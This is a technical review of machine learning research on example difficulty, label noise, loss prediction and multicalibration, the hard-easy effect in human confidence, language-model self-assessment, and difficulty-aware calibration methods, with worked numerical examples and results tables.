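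Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, built a benchmark to check what difficulty measures detect. They reviewed the original papers behind 18 measures and found that none had a quantitative test on rare but valid examples. Their benchmark covers 13 measures and three broad causes of difficulty:

- For mislabelling, they changed labels at random, more often between certain classes, or according to what an image looks like, such as calling a car a truck.
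- For outliers, they added noise to images, altered their texture, or mixed in images from an unrelated dataset.
- For atypical examples, they shifted images so that part was cut off, or zoomed in on them.

They altered a known share of the images in MNIST or CIFAR-10 in one of these ways, trained a network, and checked whether each measure ranked the altered images as the hardest. Across different networks, shares and random seeds, they ran more than 14,000 set-ups. They also ran tests on tabular data and chest X-rays.

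Random label changes and unrelated images were much easier to detect than atypical images and label errors that depended on the image. Measures that track the network's confidence during training, including Data-IQ and dataset cartography, did best overall. Gradient-based measures worked fairly well when few images were hard but fell behind as the share of hard images grew. All the measures performed poorly as that share approached half, because the hard images no longer stood out.

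The benchmark tests whether a measure can find altered images among ordinary ones, but not whether it can tell a rare image from a mislabelled one. Seedat and colleagues state that the measures cannot identify which type of hardness a dataset contains. Cropped and zoomed photographs are also a rough substitute for real rare subgroups, which may differ from common examples in more complicated ways.

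Later work suggests that mistaking difficulty for noise is common in practice. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) manually checked sentences that several noise detectors had all flagged in a dataset of simple and complex text, and found no reason to suspect noise in 38.7% of the English sentences and 33.1% of the French ones. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of examples in data used to align language models. This did not remove the drop in performance that those examples caused, and the paper concludes that wrong labels were not the main reason for it. The test is crude, however, because if only a third of those labels were wrong, flipping all of them would create twice as many errors as it corrected.

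Methods for finding label errors often ignore ambiguity. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), for example, assumes that every image has a single label that is either right or wrong. Its method found mislabelled images with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of around 80% when 60% to 80% of the labels were wrong. This result provides little evidence of how the method would perform on images on which experts would disagree.

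### The case for giving noisy examples less weight

When a high variance does come from noisy targets, giving those examples less weight makes the predictions more accurate. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity, one with a noise variance of 1 and the other with 9. The plain average of the two readings has a variance of (1 + 9) / 4 = 2.5, which is worse than using the better instrument alone. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance reduces this to 1 / (1 + 1/9) = 0.9.

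The same thing happened in Cao and colleagues' experiments when all classes were equally common and only the noise varied. Removing suspected errors raised accuracy on the noisy classes from 68.6% to 76.7%, and learned weights raised it to 75.0%. *LiLAW* (2025) describes a method that learns weights for easy, moderate and hard examples, and includes a case where difficulty did indicate bad labels. It shows the 25 images that the hard weighting picked out most strongly on a version of CIFAR-100 with label errors. All of them were mislabelled, and the network was increasingly predicting their true classes despite the wrong labels.

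Choosing the wrong weights can greatly reduce accuracy, however. When Cao and colleagues inverted the learned weights, accuracy on the noisy classes fell to 13.1%. Inverting the strengths of their adaptive regularisation only reduced it from 80.7% to 73.2%, which was still better than ordinary training. This is a good reason to adjust the regularisation rather than the weights when the cause of the difficulty is unknown.

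Raising the weight of every group with a high loss is no safer. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) shows that Group DRO, which does this, concentrates on groups with a lot of unavoidable noise and may neglect the rest. For example, suppose group A has a loss of 0.55 that could fall to 0.50, while group B has a loss of 0.40 that could fall to 0.10. Group DRO would focus on A, although B's loss could fall six times as far. The paper's alternative compares how far each group is from its own lowest achievable loss. This correctly puts B first, but the lowest achievable loss is hard to estimate for a group with few examples.

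### Evidence on rare and minority groups

Few studies directly test whether learning a variance harms minority groups. The clearest demonstration is a small experiment by Stirn and colleagues, in which a network trained with the Gaussian loss missed an isolated point that had no noise. The experiment used only two isolated points on a curve, which is much simpler than a real population.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, apply the argument to datasets in which some target values are rare, such as very old ages. They argue that examples with rare targets tend to have large residuals, so the Gaussian loss weakens their signal most. Their remedy reverses the effect of the variance by giving each example's squared error the weight

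1 + w × σ

where w is larger for rarer target values and σ is the predicted standard deviation. With w = 1, examples with standard deviations of 1 and 10 get weights of 2 and 11. The Gaussian loss would give them 1 and 0.01.

On two face datasets and one virus protein dataset, the full method had the lowest error on rare targets by two of the three measures reported. The method also changes how the network arranges its features, so these results do not isolate the effect of the weights. The formula can still fail to separate causes, because a blurred photograph of an 80-year-old gets more weight than a clear one. Since w depends only on the target, an unusual-looking person of a common age gets little extra protection.

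Other researchers have used uncertainty to favour rare classes. *Striking the Right Balance with Uncertainty* (2019) gives uncertain classes larger regions of the feature space, and *Class Uncertainty* (2023) gives them more weight in the loss. Both approaches work best if uncertainty mostly reflects rarity. Uncertainty did reflect rarity, at least partly, in *On the Calibration of Uncertainty Estimation in LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation* (2023), a study of laser scans of streets. Giving rare classes more weight made the network much better at detecting cyclists and less uncertain about them, although results for some common classes got slightly worse.

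Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, studied minority groups in systems that abstain when the predicted variance is high. In their artificial example, 90% of people belong to the majority. Both groups have the same average target at every input, but one input, x₂, has opposite effects on their noise. With the other input fixed at 0.5, the variances are:

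| x₂ | Majority's noise | Minority's noise | Best variance if the group is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.065 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.185 |

A system that abstains when its predicted variance is high will answer when x₂ is near 0, which is where the minority's targets are noisiest. Abstaining more often therefore makes the remaining predictions less accurate for the minority. The same thing happened on real data about the medical expenses of 1,000 people, 338 of whom were men. As a mean-variance network abstained more often, its error fell for women and rose for men.

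Shah and colleagues also report figures that allow a rough test of the conjecture about training. They compared a single network trained using the Gaussian loss to a pair of networks, one trained to predict the mean using squared error and the other trained on the residuals. The table gives the squared error for each group, averaged over all abstention rates. In the crime data, each example is a US community, and the minority group consists of communities where at least 20% of residents are Black.

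| Dataset and group | Gaussian loss | Squared error, variance learned separately |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses, women (majority) | 0.0342 | 0.0129 |
| Medical expenses, men (minority) | 0.0442 | 0.0175 |
| Crime, majority | 0.0040 | 0.0060 |
| Crime, minority | 0.0345 | 0.0442 |

The Gaussian loss gave about 2.5 times the error for both groups on medical expenses, and a lower error for both on crime. It did not harm only the minority in either dataset. This is weak evidence against the conjecture, because the minorities are not really rare, making up about a third and a quarter of the data. The errors also depend on both the accuracy of the mean and the choice of when to abstain, and those for medical expenses varied widely between runs.

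Comparing the average predicted variance of two groups would not settle the question either. *Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* (2023) points out that a model can be equally uncertain about two groups and still be less accurate for one of them. A proper test would compare the Gaussian loss with squared error, as suggested earlier, but on a subgroup known to be rare and not noisy. An overall average can hide damage to such a subgroup. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) raises this problem for signs that differ only in a detail such as hand shape, and leaves the test for future work. If such signs made up 2% of the data and their accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.6 percentage points.

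## What difficulty reveals about miscalibration

A classifier can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident on hard examples if it is underconfident on easy ones. Suppose a bank's classifier gives every borrower an 80% chance of repaying a loan. Half the borrowers have long credit records, and 95% of them repay. The other half have short records, and 65% repay. Since 80% of all borrowers repay, the classifier is calibrated overall.

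The squared loss for one borrower is (y − p)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.8, the loss is 0.04 for a borrower who repays and 0.64 for one who does not. If every borrower really had an 80% chance of repaying, the average loss would be 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The true averages are different:

| Borrowers | Predicted probability | Share who repay | Loss implied by the prediction | True average loss |
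|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long records (easy) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Short records (hard) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The gap between the last two columns reveals the miscalibration. Difficulty alone would not reveal it. If the classifier gave the hard half a probability of 0.65, those borrowers would still be hard to predict, with an average loss of 0.23, but that would match the loss implied by the prediction.

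### Loss predictors

A loss predictor is a model that estimates the loss another model will incur on a given input. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, study when training one is worthwhile. A classifier's probabilities already imply an estimate of its own loss. For squared loss, this self-estimate is p(1 − p), or 0.16 in the example. A useful loss predictor has to be more accurate than that, so they define its advantage as

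advantage = average (loss − self-estimate)² − average (loss − predicted loss)²

Individual losses in the example are either 0.04 or 0.64, so even the best loss predictor misses most of them by a wide margin. The self-estimate of 0.16 has a mean squared error of 0.0576. A loss predictor that outputs 0.07 for long records and 0.25 for short ones has a mean squared error of 0.0495, which is 0.0081 lower.

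### Why an advantage requires a failure of multicalibration

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, or calibration within many subgroups at once, in 2018. The formal definition uses a class of test functions c, each of which gives every input a weight between −1 and 1. The multicalibration error is the largest value, over all the functions in the class, of

| average of c(x) × (y − p(x)) |

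One possible test function is 1 for long records and −1 for short ones. The average of y − p is 0.15 for long records and −0.15 for short ones, so its product with this function averages 0.15, and the error is at least that large. Plain calibration allows only test functions that depend on the predicted probability. That probability is the same for every borrower here, so any such function is constant and gives an average of zero.

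Calibration alone does not guarantee a low loss, as the model that always answered "cat" shows. According to *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), multicalibration over a rich class of subgroups does guarantee one. The guarantee does not cover subgroups outside that class, so multicalibration would miss the bank's problem if no function in the class separated long records from short ones.

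The main theorem of Gollakota and colleagues is that a loss predictor can have an advantage over the self-estimate only if the classifier violates multicalibration, and that a violation of the relevant kind always makes an advantage possible. The proof starts from an identity, which for squared loss is

loss − self-estimate = (1 − 2p)(y − p)

With p = 0.8, the right side is −0.12 for a borrower who repays and 0.48 for one who does not, which matches 0.04 − 0.16 and 0.64 − 0.16. The error in the self-estimate is therefore the classifier's own residual, y − p, multiplied by a number known in advance. To improve on the self-estimate, a loss predictor has to identify inputs where the residual tends to be positive or negative, which are the same inputs a multicalibration test is designed to detect.

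The argument also works in reverse. Suppose a function δ(x) takes values between −1 and 1, and its product with the right side of the identity averages β. Adding βδ(x) to the self-estimate then gives an advantage of at least β². In the bank example, let δ be −1 for long records and 1 for short ones. The average product is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, so the new estimates are 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 for long records and 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 for short ones. These are the true average losses, and the advantage is 0.09² = 0.0081.

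Because the advantage depends on a square, it can be small even when miscalibration is serious. Here the advantage is less than 0.01, although the probabilities are wrong by 15 percentage points.

What the loss predictor can use as input determines which kind of calibration it tests:

| Inputs to the loss predictor | What an advantage reveals |
|---|---|
| Only the predicted probability | A failure of ordinary calibration |
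| The probability and the original inputs | A failure of multicalibration |
| Those plus another representation, such as the network's hidden features | A failure of multicalibration for groups defined by that representation |

The theorem holds for any proper loss, meaning one for which the true probability is the best prediction. It concerns the best loss predictor in a class, so a failed attempt to train one does not prove that the classifier is multicalibrated.

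### Experiments on bank data

Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on two public datasets, one about credit card defaults and one about a bank's marketing calls. They trained six types of classifier and four types of loss predictor, which received the inputs and the classifier's probability. They measured multicalibration error as the largest calibration error in any of 13 or 15 subgroups, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender.

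Loss predictors had a larger advantage over classifiers with higher multicalibration error, and this held for every type of loss predictor. For decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes, which were poorly calibrated, the advantage was also larger in subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups.

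The last result implies that, on small tables of data, an ordinary neural network's probabilities may already contain nearly all the information the inputs provide about its loss. The experiments do not test the theorem's exact bounds, because a few predefined subgroups are a much smaller class than the functions a loss predictor can learn. They also cover only two datasets, both from banking.

### The exception at 0.5

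The factor 1 − 2p in the identity is zero when p = 0.5. The squared loss is then 0.25 whether the label is 0 or 1, so the self-estimate of 0.25 is always exact. A classifier that gives every borrower a probability of 0.5 would estimate its loss perfectly even if 95% of them repaid.

Miscalibration is also hard to detect near 0.5. If the true rate is 15 percentage points below the predicted probability, the true loss exceeds the self-estimate by these amounts:

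| Predicted probability | True rate | Self-estimate | True average loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.240 | 0.270 | 0.030 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.048 | 0.183 | 0.135 |

An accurate estimate of the loss therefore does not prove that the probabilities are right. Each proper loss has its own blind spot, at the prediction where its value does not depend on the label. Gollakota and colleagues suggest checking a classifier with several losses that have different blind spots.

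### Separate loss heads and extra information

Some networks have a second output, or head, that learns to predict the loss of the first from the same hidden features. By the theorem, if the classifier has such a head, either the head is hardly better than the self-estimate, which requires no extra computation, or it is better because the main output could still improve. The first outcome is preferable at the end of training. During training, the head may still be useful for finding groups on which the classifier is miscalibrated.

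This does not make a mean-variance network's variance head redundant, because a predicted mean does not imply a self-estimate. Gollakota and colleagues make a similar exception for image segmentation.

Extra information changes the conclusion for classifiers as well. Suppose a company trains a classifier to detect a disease from X-rays, and a hospital using it also has each patient's medical history. Even if the classifier is multicalibrated for every group that can be identified from an X-ray, a loss predictor that uses the history can still beat the classifier's self-estimate. This would not mean the company trained its classifier badly, because its data did not include the history. A large pre-trained model can also supply extra information. Gollakota and colleagues cite work that looks for a classifier's errors using features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

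### Loss prediction in practice

Loss predictors are usually used to decide which examples need attention. In 2019, Donggeun Yoo and In So Kweon proposed training one alongside the main network for active learning, which means choosing the examples that people should label next. Segment Anything, a widely used model that outlines objects in images, has a module that predicts the quality of each outline. Its developers used this module when collecting more training data. According to Gollakota and colleagues, later uses include sending inputs to a stronger model, diagnosing failures and reconstructing MRI scans.

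A high predicted loss can come from noise, which more labels of the same kind will not remove. Salem Lahlou and colleagues (2021) therefore define epistemic uncertainty as excess loss, the part of a model's loss beyond what the best possible predictor would incur. To estimate it, one subtracts an estimate of the noise from the predicted loss. In the bank example, the best predictor that knows only the length of the record has a loss of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for long records and 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 for short ones:

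| Borrowers | Predicted loss | Loss from noise | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long records (easy) | 0.0700 | 0.0475 | 0.0225 |
| Short records (hard) | 0.2500 | 0.2275 | 0.0225 |

Someone who ranked borrowers by predicted loss would collect labels only for the hard half, although the classifier has just as much to gain from the easy half. Subtracting the noise from the predicted loss corrects this but requires an accurate noise estimate. Overestimating the noise in the hard half by 10% would make its excess loss disappear. Subtracting the classifier's self-estimate of 0.16 instead would also fail, because it would give −0.09 for the easy half and 0.09 for the hard half, when the classifier has equally much to gain from both.

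More recently, Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested image classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images, then trained a small loss predictor on its features using the other 20%. After every epoch, they measured how much the loss predictor's advantage on test images had changed since the first epoch. The advantage hardly changed on CIFAR-10, but it grew considerably on CIFAR-100 and even more on StanfordCars, a set of photographs labelled by car model. Rescaling all the confidences with a single temperature did not prevent the growth, so general overconfidence is probably not the whole explanation. For an ensemble of five networks, the advantage changed little on any of the datasets.

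These results suggest that a single network's confidence misses more information about its errors on harder tasks. However, they show the change in advantage since the first epoch rather than the total advantage, so a method with a large but steady advantage would show no change. Rabanser and Papernot also derive a bound on how badly confidence can rank examples when no loss predictor has much of an advantage. Their proof replaces the squared error of a yes-or-no prediction with the error itself, but the two have opposite signs when the classifier wrongly answers "yes", so the bound does not follow as written.

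### The hard-easy effect in people

The bank's classifier is overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff drew attention to it in human judgment in 1977. In a typical experiment, people choose between two answers to a question, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, and then state their confidence from 0.5 (a guess) to 1 (certainty). Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets.

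Researchers have attributed the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, to biases in thinking, such as searching memory mainly for evidence that supports the chosen answer. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) argues that statistical artifacts can produce much of the effect without any such bias.

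One cause is that the confidence scale runs only from 0.5 to 1. People report their confidence with some random error, which can only lower the report of someone who is certain and only raise the report of someone who is guessing. This error therefore looks like underconfidence on easy questions and overconfidence on hard ones.

Another cause is that researchers use the share of correct answers both to measure difficulty and to calculate overconfidence, which is average confidence minus that share. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of being right on every question and always reports a confidence of 0.8. On two tests of 20 questions, this person might by luck get 14 and 18 right. The person then appears overconfident by 0.10 on the first test, which looks hard, and underconfident by 0.10 on the second, which looks easy.

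A third cause is regression to the mean. Confidence and accuracy are only partly correlated, so tests with unusually low accuracy tend to have confidence closer to average. Juslin and colleagues accept that part of this effect is real, because the same tests would give the same result again, but they doubt it reflects biased thinking.

The choice of questions also matters. Test writers like surprising facts, so their questions may include too many for which sensible reasoning gives the wrong answer. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of results from such selected questions with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined group, such as all the countries in the world:

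| | Selected questions | Randomly drawn questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Share correct | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Overconfidence | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Random questions were easier, but this does not explain the whole difference in overconfidence. On question sets where people got about 65% right, overconfidence was 0.10 for selected questions and 0.05 for random ones.

They then corrected 17 of their own sets of results, all from random questions. To avoid using the same score twice, they measured difficulty on one part of the questions and overconfidence on the rest. The slope in the table is the change in overconfidence per unit increase in the share correct, so a slope of zero means no hard-easy effect.

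| Correction | Slope |
|---|---|
| None | −0.63 |
| Limited scale | −0.41 |
| Score used twice | −0.42 |
| Both | −0.20 |

The final slope has a 95% confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.07, so the data are consistent with no effect, but also with one about three quarters of the original size. The corrections are strong evidence that researchers had exaggerated the effect, but much weaker evidence that it does not exist.

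*The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (Merkle, 2009) proves that the effect appears whenever average confidence varies less between tests than accuracy does. In realistic two-choice experiments, almost everyone meets this condition, even someone whose confidence is exactly right on every question. Merkle concludes that finding the effect cannot help researchers choose between explanations of how people form their confidence.

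The bank's classifier is different because its two groups are defined by the length of the credit record, not by who repaid. With 1,000 borrowers in each group, the share who repay would have a standard error of at most about 1.6 percentage points, too small to explain a gap of 15 points. Grouping examples by whether the classifier got them right, by contrast, will show overconfidence on the "hard" ones no matter how good the classifier is.

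### Whether language models' confidence follows difficulty

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for the hard-easy effect in eleven language models. Across six sets of questions, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. The models were overconfident on logic questions from the law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%. On easier science and reading questions, every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident. These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty.

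LifeEval is designed to vary only difficulty. Given a person's sex and current age, a model estimates the age at death and states its confidence that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. For a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

The slope in the table is how much overconfidence rises per unit of difficulty, where difficulty is 1 minus the best achievable probability of success. A slope near 0 means that confidence falls as fast as it should. We would expect a slope near 1 if confidence had no relation to difficulty.

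| Model | Type | Average confidence (%) | True probability (%) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2 | 54.4 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4 | 53.8 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1 | 54.5 | 0.18 |
| OpenAI o3 | Reasoning | 54.1 | 54.2 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8 | 54.0 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6 | 53.8 | 0.19 |
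| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8 | 54.5 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7 | 53.3 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0 | 53.5 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9 | 48.4 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8 | 53.0 | 1.00 |

The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better. Their confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94 on average, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Most of the chat models were also older or smaller, so reasoning may not be the only cause. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier.

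LifeEval avoids the problem of using a noisy score twice, because the life tables give exact probabilities. The limited probability scale could still contribute to miscalibration, since a true probability of 9.6% leaves more room to overestimate than to underestimate.

Nearly all the difficulty in LifeEval comes from noise. The best possible estimates would succeed 56.8% of the time on average, and most models came within four percentage points of that. Each question also includes the margin that makes it easy or hard. LifeEval therefore tests whether a model's confidence follows the randomness visible in the question, not whether the model can recognise questions it handles badly.

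### Whether language models recognise what is hard for them

Results are worse when difficulty depends on the model's own abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), language models estimated their chance of solving Python programming tasks before trying them. The paper concludes that their limited awareness of their own abilities makes them worse at deciding which high-stakes tasks to attempt.

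A review, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), reports that leading models predict their own success better than chance, but that familiarity with the task does not improve their predictions and reasoning models predict no better than others. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which every model tested was overconfident about its own success. Both papers may be describing the same experiments, so they may not be independent evidence. The finding about reasoning models is compatible with LifeEval, because a model can judge how much lifespans vary without judging its own abilities.

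In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models took a graduate economics exam and rated the difficulty of each problem. They could identify the hardest problems, but their ratings of the other problems were barely related to how often they solved them. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on problems the models had rated as easy. Part of this effect is unavoidable because a model that already fails a problem cannot do worse on it.

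A model's behaviour can contain information about difficulty even if its ratings do not. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured the difficulty of a mathematics problem by the share of other models that got it wrong. The eight reference models were Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-14B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Small 24B, OLMo-2-13B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The measure leaves out the model under study, so that model's own mistakes don't affect which problems count as hard. This avoids one of the artefacts in the research on people.

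One of their signals is inconsistency under rewording. They present a problem in seven equivalent versions, including a Chinese translation, and measure the fraction of the 21 pairs of answers that don't match. On one problem, Qwen3-8B answered E twice and A three times and gave no usable answer twice. One pair of Es and three pairs of As match, so the inconsistency is 1 − 4/21 = 0.81. The model answered the original version correctly, but 75% of the reference models got it wrong.

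The table gives average rank correlations with difficulty for two sets of 500 competition problems, E2H-AMC and HARP. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary when it attempts the same problem several times, and token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next word or word fragment.

| Signal | E2H-AMC, all problems | HARP, all problems | E2H-AMC, answered correctly | HARP, answered correctly |
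|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency under rewording | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Length of solution | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Average token entropy | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The first three signals remain informative on problems that the model solved, so they do more than detect its mistakes. Solution length does about as well as the other two and requires no extra answers. In tests of Phi-4-14B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-120B, inconsistency was also related to difficulty on reading, logic and general knowledge questions.

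Difficulty for other models is only a rough guide to difficulty in general. It correlated at 0.54 with human-based ratings on E2H-AMC and at 0.35 on HARP. When Bao and colleagues split the reference models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.85 on E2H-AMC but only 0.52 on HARP. These results also do not show that any model was miscalibrated. To show miscalibration, a signal would have to predict a model's errors better than the model's own confidence does. Gollakota and colleagues make this comparison.

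Bao and colleagues also checked whether the hardest questions are the best ones to pass to a stronger model. They sorted 200 questions into four bands and compared the accuracy of GPT-5.4 with the average for Gemma and Phi:

| Band | GPT-5.4 (%) | Gemma and Phi (%) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 33.3 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Hard | 68.6 | 22.9 | 45.7 |
| Easy | 91.9 | 60.8 | 31.1 |
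| Easiest | 93.7 | 100 | −6.3 |

The gain was largest in the second-hardest band, because GPT-5.4 also failed most of the hardest questions. The exact scores of 0 and 100% suggest that the answers from Gemma and Phi helped define the bands, which would exaggerate the gain at the hard end and reduce it at the easy end. In a separate test, Bao and colleagues sent GPT-5.5 only the questions with a middling level of inconsistency. Accuracy was 0.3 to 4.4 percentage points higher than with the best alternative rule, but the improvement was less than one point in three of the four comparisons.

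## Adjusting confidence and prediction intervals to difficulty

Temperature scaling, a popular way to correct an overconfident classifier, applies the same correction to every example. It divides all the class scores z by a single number T before softmax turns them into probabilities:

p = softmax(z / T)

A temperature T above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. Practitioners usually choose the T that minimizes negative log-likelihood on a held-out calibration set. Changing T does not change which class has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same.

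Suppose a two-class network is overconfident on both easy and hard images. The gap between its two scores is 5 on every easy image and 3 on every hard one, and the calibration set contains equal numbers of each. The best single temperature is then 2.16:

| Images | Original confidence | Confidence at T = 2.16 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Hard | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

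The network is now underconfident on the easy images and still overconfident on the hard ones. Temperatures of about 1.4 for the easy images and 3.5 for the hard ones would correct both.

Any correction that treated low and high confidence differently could also fix this example, because the hard images already have lower confidence. But real images can differ greatly in difficulty at almost the same confidence. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2026) shows two CIFAR-100 images that a network classified with confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. The true class ranked first for one image and 27th for the other.

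### A temperature for each example

One solution is to let the temperature depend on the input. In a simple version,

T(x) = a + b × d(x)

where d(x) is a difficulty score that does not need the label. The numbers a and b are again those with the lowest negative log-likelihood on the calibration set. If d is 0 for the easy images above and 1 for the hard ones, a = 1.4 and b = 2.1 give the right temperature for each.

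Jang and Lee mention several methods of this kind. Rizve and colleagues (2022) measure how much the top probability varies when they alter an image slightly, and use that variance for temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues (2025) use the gap between the class scores, which takes no extra passes through the network. A method from 2021 first groups images by their response to transformations that remove detail but keep the label.

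With two classes, a single temperature cannot change which of two examples has the higher confidence, but separate temperatures can. Two images that each have a gap of 4 between their class scores would have confidences of 0.95 and 0.76 at temperatures of 1.4 and 3.5. Separate temperatures can therefore also improve the choice of which examples to leave unanswered, but a poor difficulty score can move confidence in the wrong direction.

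### Penalising confidence on hard training images

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction*, adjust confidence during training instead. Ordinary training pushes the network towards 100% confidence in every label, however unclear the image. Their method weakens that push for hard images:

1. Run every training image through the large pre-trained model CLIP and record the features in its next-to-last layer.
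2. Fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, with a separate mean for each class and one covariance for all of them. Fit another Gaussian to all the images together.
3. Measure the squared distance from each image to the mean of its labelled class and to the overall mean, taking the spread of the features into account. The difficulty d is the first distance minus the second.
4. Convert the difficulties to weights s between 0 and 1, in proportion to exp(d / 0.7), with the hardest image close to 1.
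5. Train the classifier with the loss −log p_y − α × s × H(p).

Here p_y is the probability of the label, α sets the overall strength, and H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Subtracting the entropy rewards the network for spreading its probability over more classes, and the reward is larger for hard images.

Suppose a typical elephant is at a distance of 3 from its class mean and 5 from the overall mean, which gives a difficulty of −2. A strange elephant at distances of 6 and 6.5 has a difficulty of −0.5. If the strange one is the hardest image in the set, the weights are 0.12 and 1. (The paper's printed formulas put a minus sign in front of both distances, which would reverse the ranking, but its text describes the version given here.)

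The table shows results for a ResNet-34 on ImageNet. Calibration error is the expected calibration error in percentage points.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.56 | 5.30 |
| Label smoothing | 73.69 | 3.99 |
| Penalty on large class scores | 73.21 | 2.63 |
| Constant entropy penalty | 73.68 | 3.72 |
| Entropy penalty weighted by difficulty | 74.11 | 1.60 |

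Calibration error also fell from 3.98 to 1.21 on CIFAR-10 and from 7.25 to 3.41 on CIFAR-100. On deliberately corrupted ImageNet photographs, the advantage over the other methods grew as the corruption became more severe.

A short calculation shows why a constant penalty works less well. For a single training image with 1,000 classes and a penalty weight of λ, the loss is lowest at the confidence p that satisfies

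log(p / (1 − p)) = 1 / (λp) − log 999

With λ = 0.2, that confidence is only 0.66, even if the image is perfectly clear. The table compares it with the calibration errors that Cui and colleagues measured at different strengths:

| Strength α | Best confidence under a constant penalty | Calibration error, constant penalty | Calibration error, weighted by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
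| 0.10 | 0.97 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.20 | 0.66 | 15.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 33.3 | 1.7 |

Most images are easy, so a strong constant penalty makes the network badly underconfident on them. When the penalty depends on difficulty, an easy image with s = 0.12 has an effective λ of 0.024 at α = 0.2, and its best confidence is still almost 1.

Calibration error also depends on how difficulty is scored. Replacing CLIP with a model trained on ImageNet-21k labels raised the error from 1.60 to 2.70, and using only the distance to the class mean raised it to about 2.1. A related method that ranks examples by how often the network gets them right during training did slightly better on CIFAR-10 (0.96) but worse on ImageNet (2.27).

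The method did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. On ImageNet, the chance that a correct prediction has higher confidence than an incorrect one rose only from 86.0% to 86.5%. Much of the improvement in calibration therefore seems to come from lowering confidence to a suitable level, which temperature scaling can also do with far less computation. The main comparison covers only training losses, so it does not show how much of the gain would remain after temperature scaling.

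Peng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Perception and Semantic Aware Regularization for Sequential Confidence Calibration*, use a similar idea for reading text in photographs and recognising speech. They warn that one calibration strength for all examples can leave some underconfident and others overconfident. In their method, the network's own probability for the correct text, p, sets the strength:

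0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − p)²

An easy word with p = 0.9 gets a strength of 0.02, and a hard one with p = 0.2 gets 0.64. The extra probability goes to similar text, such as the same word with an "l" in place of an "i".

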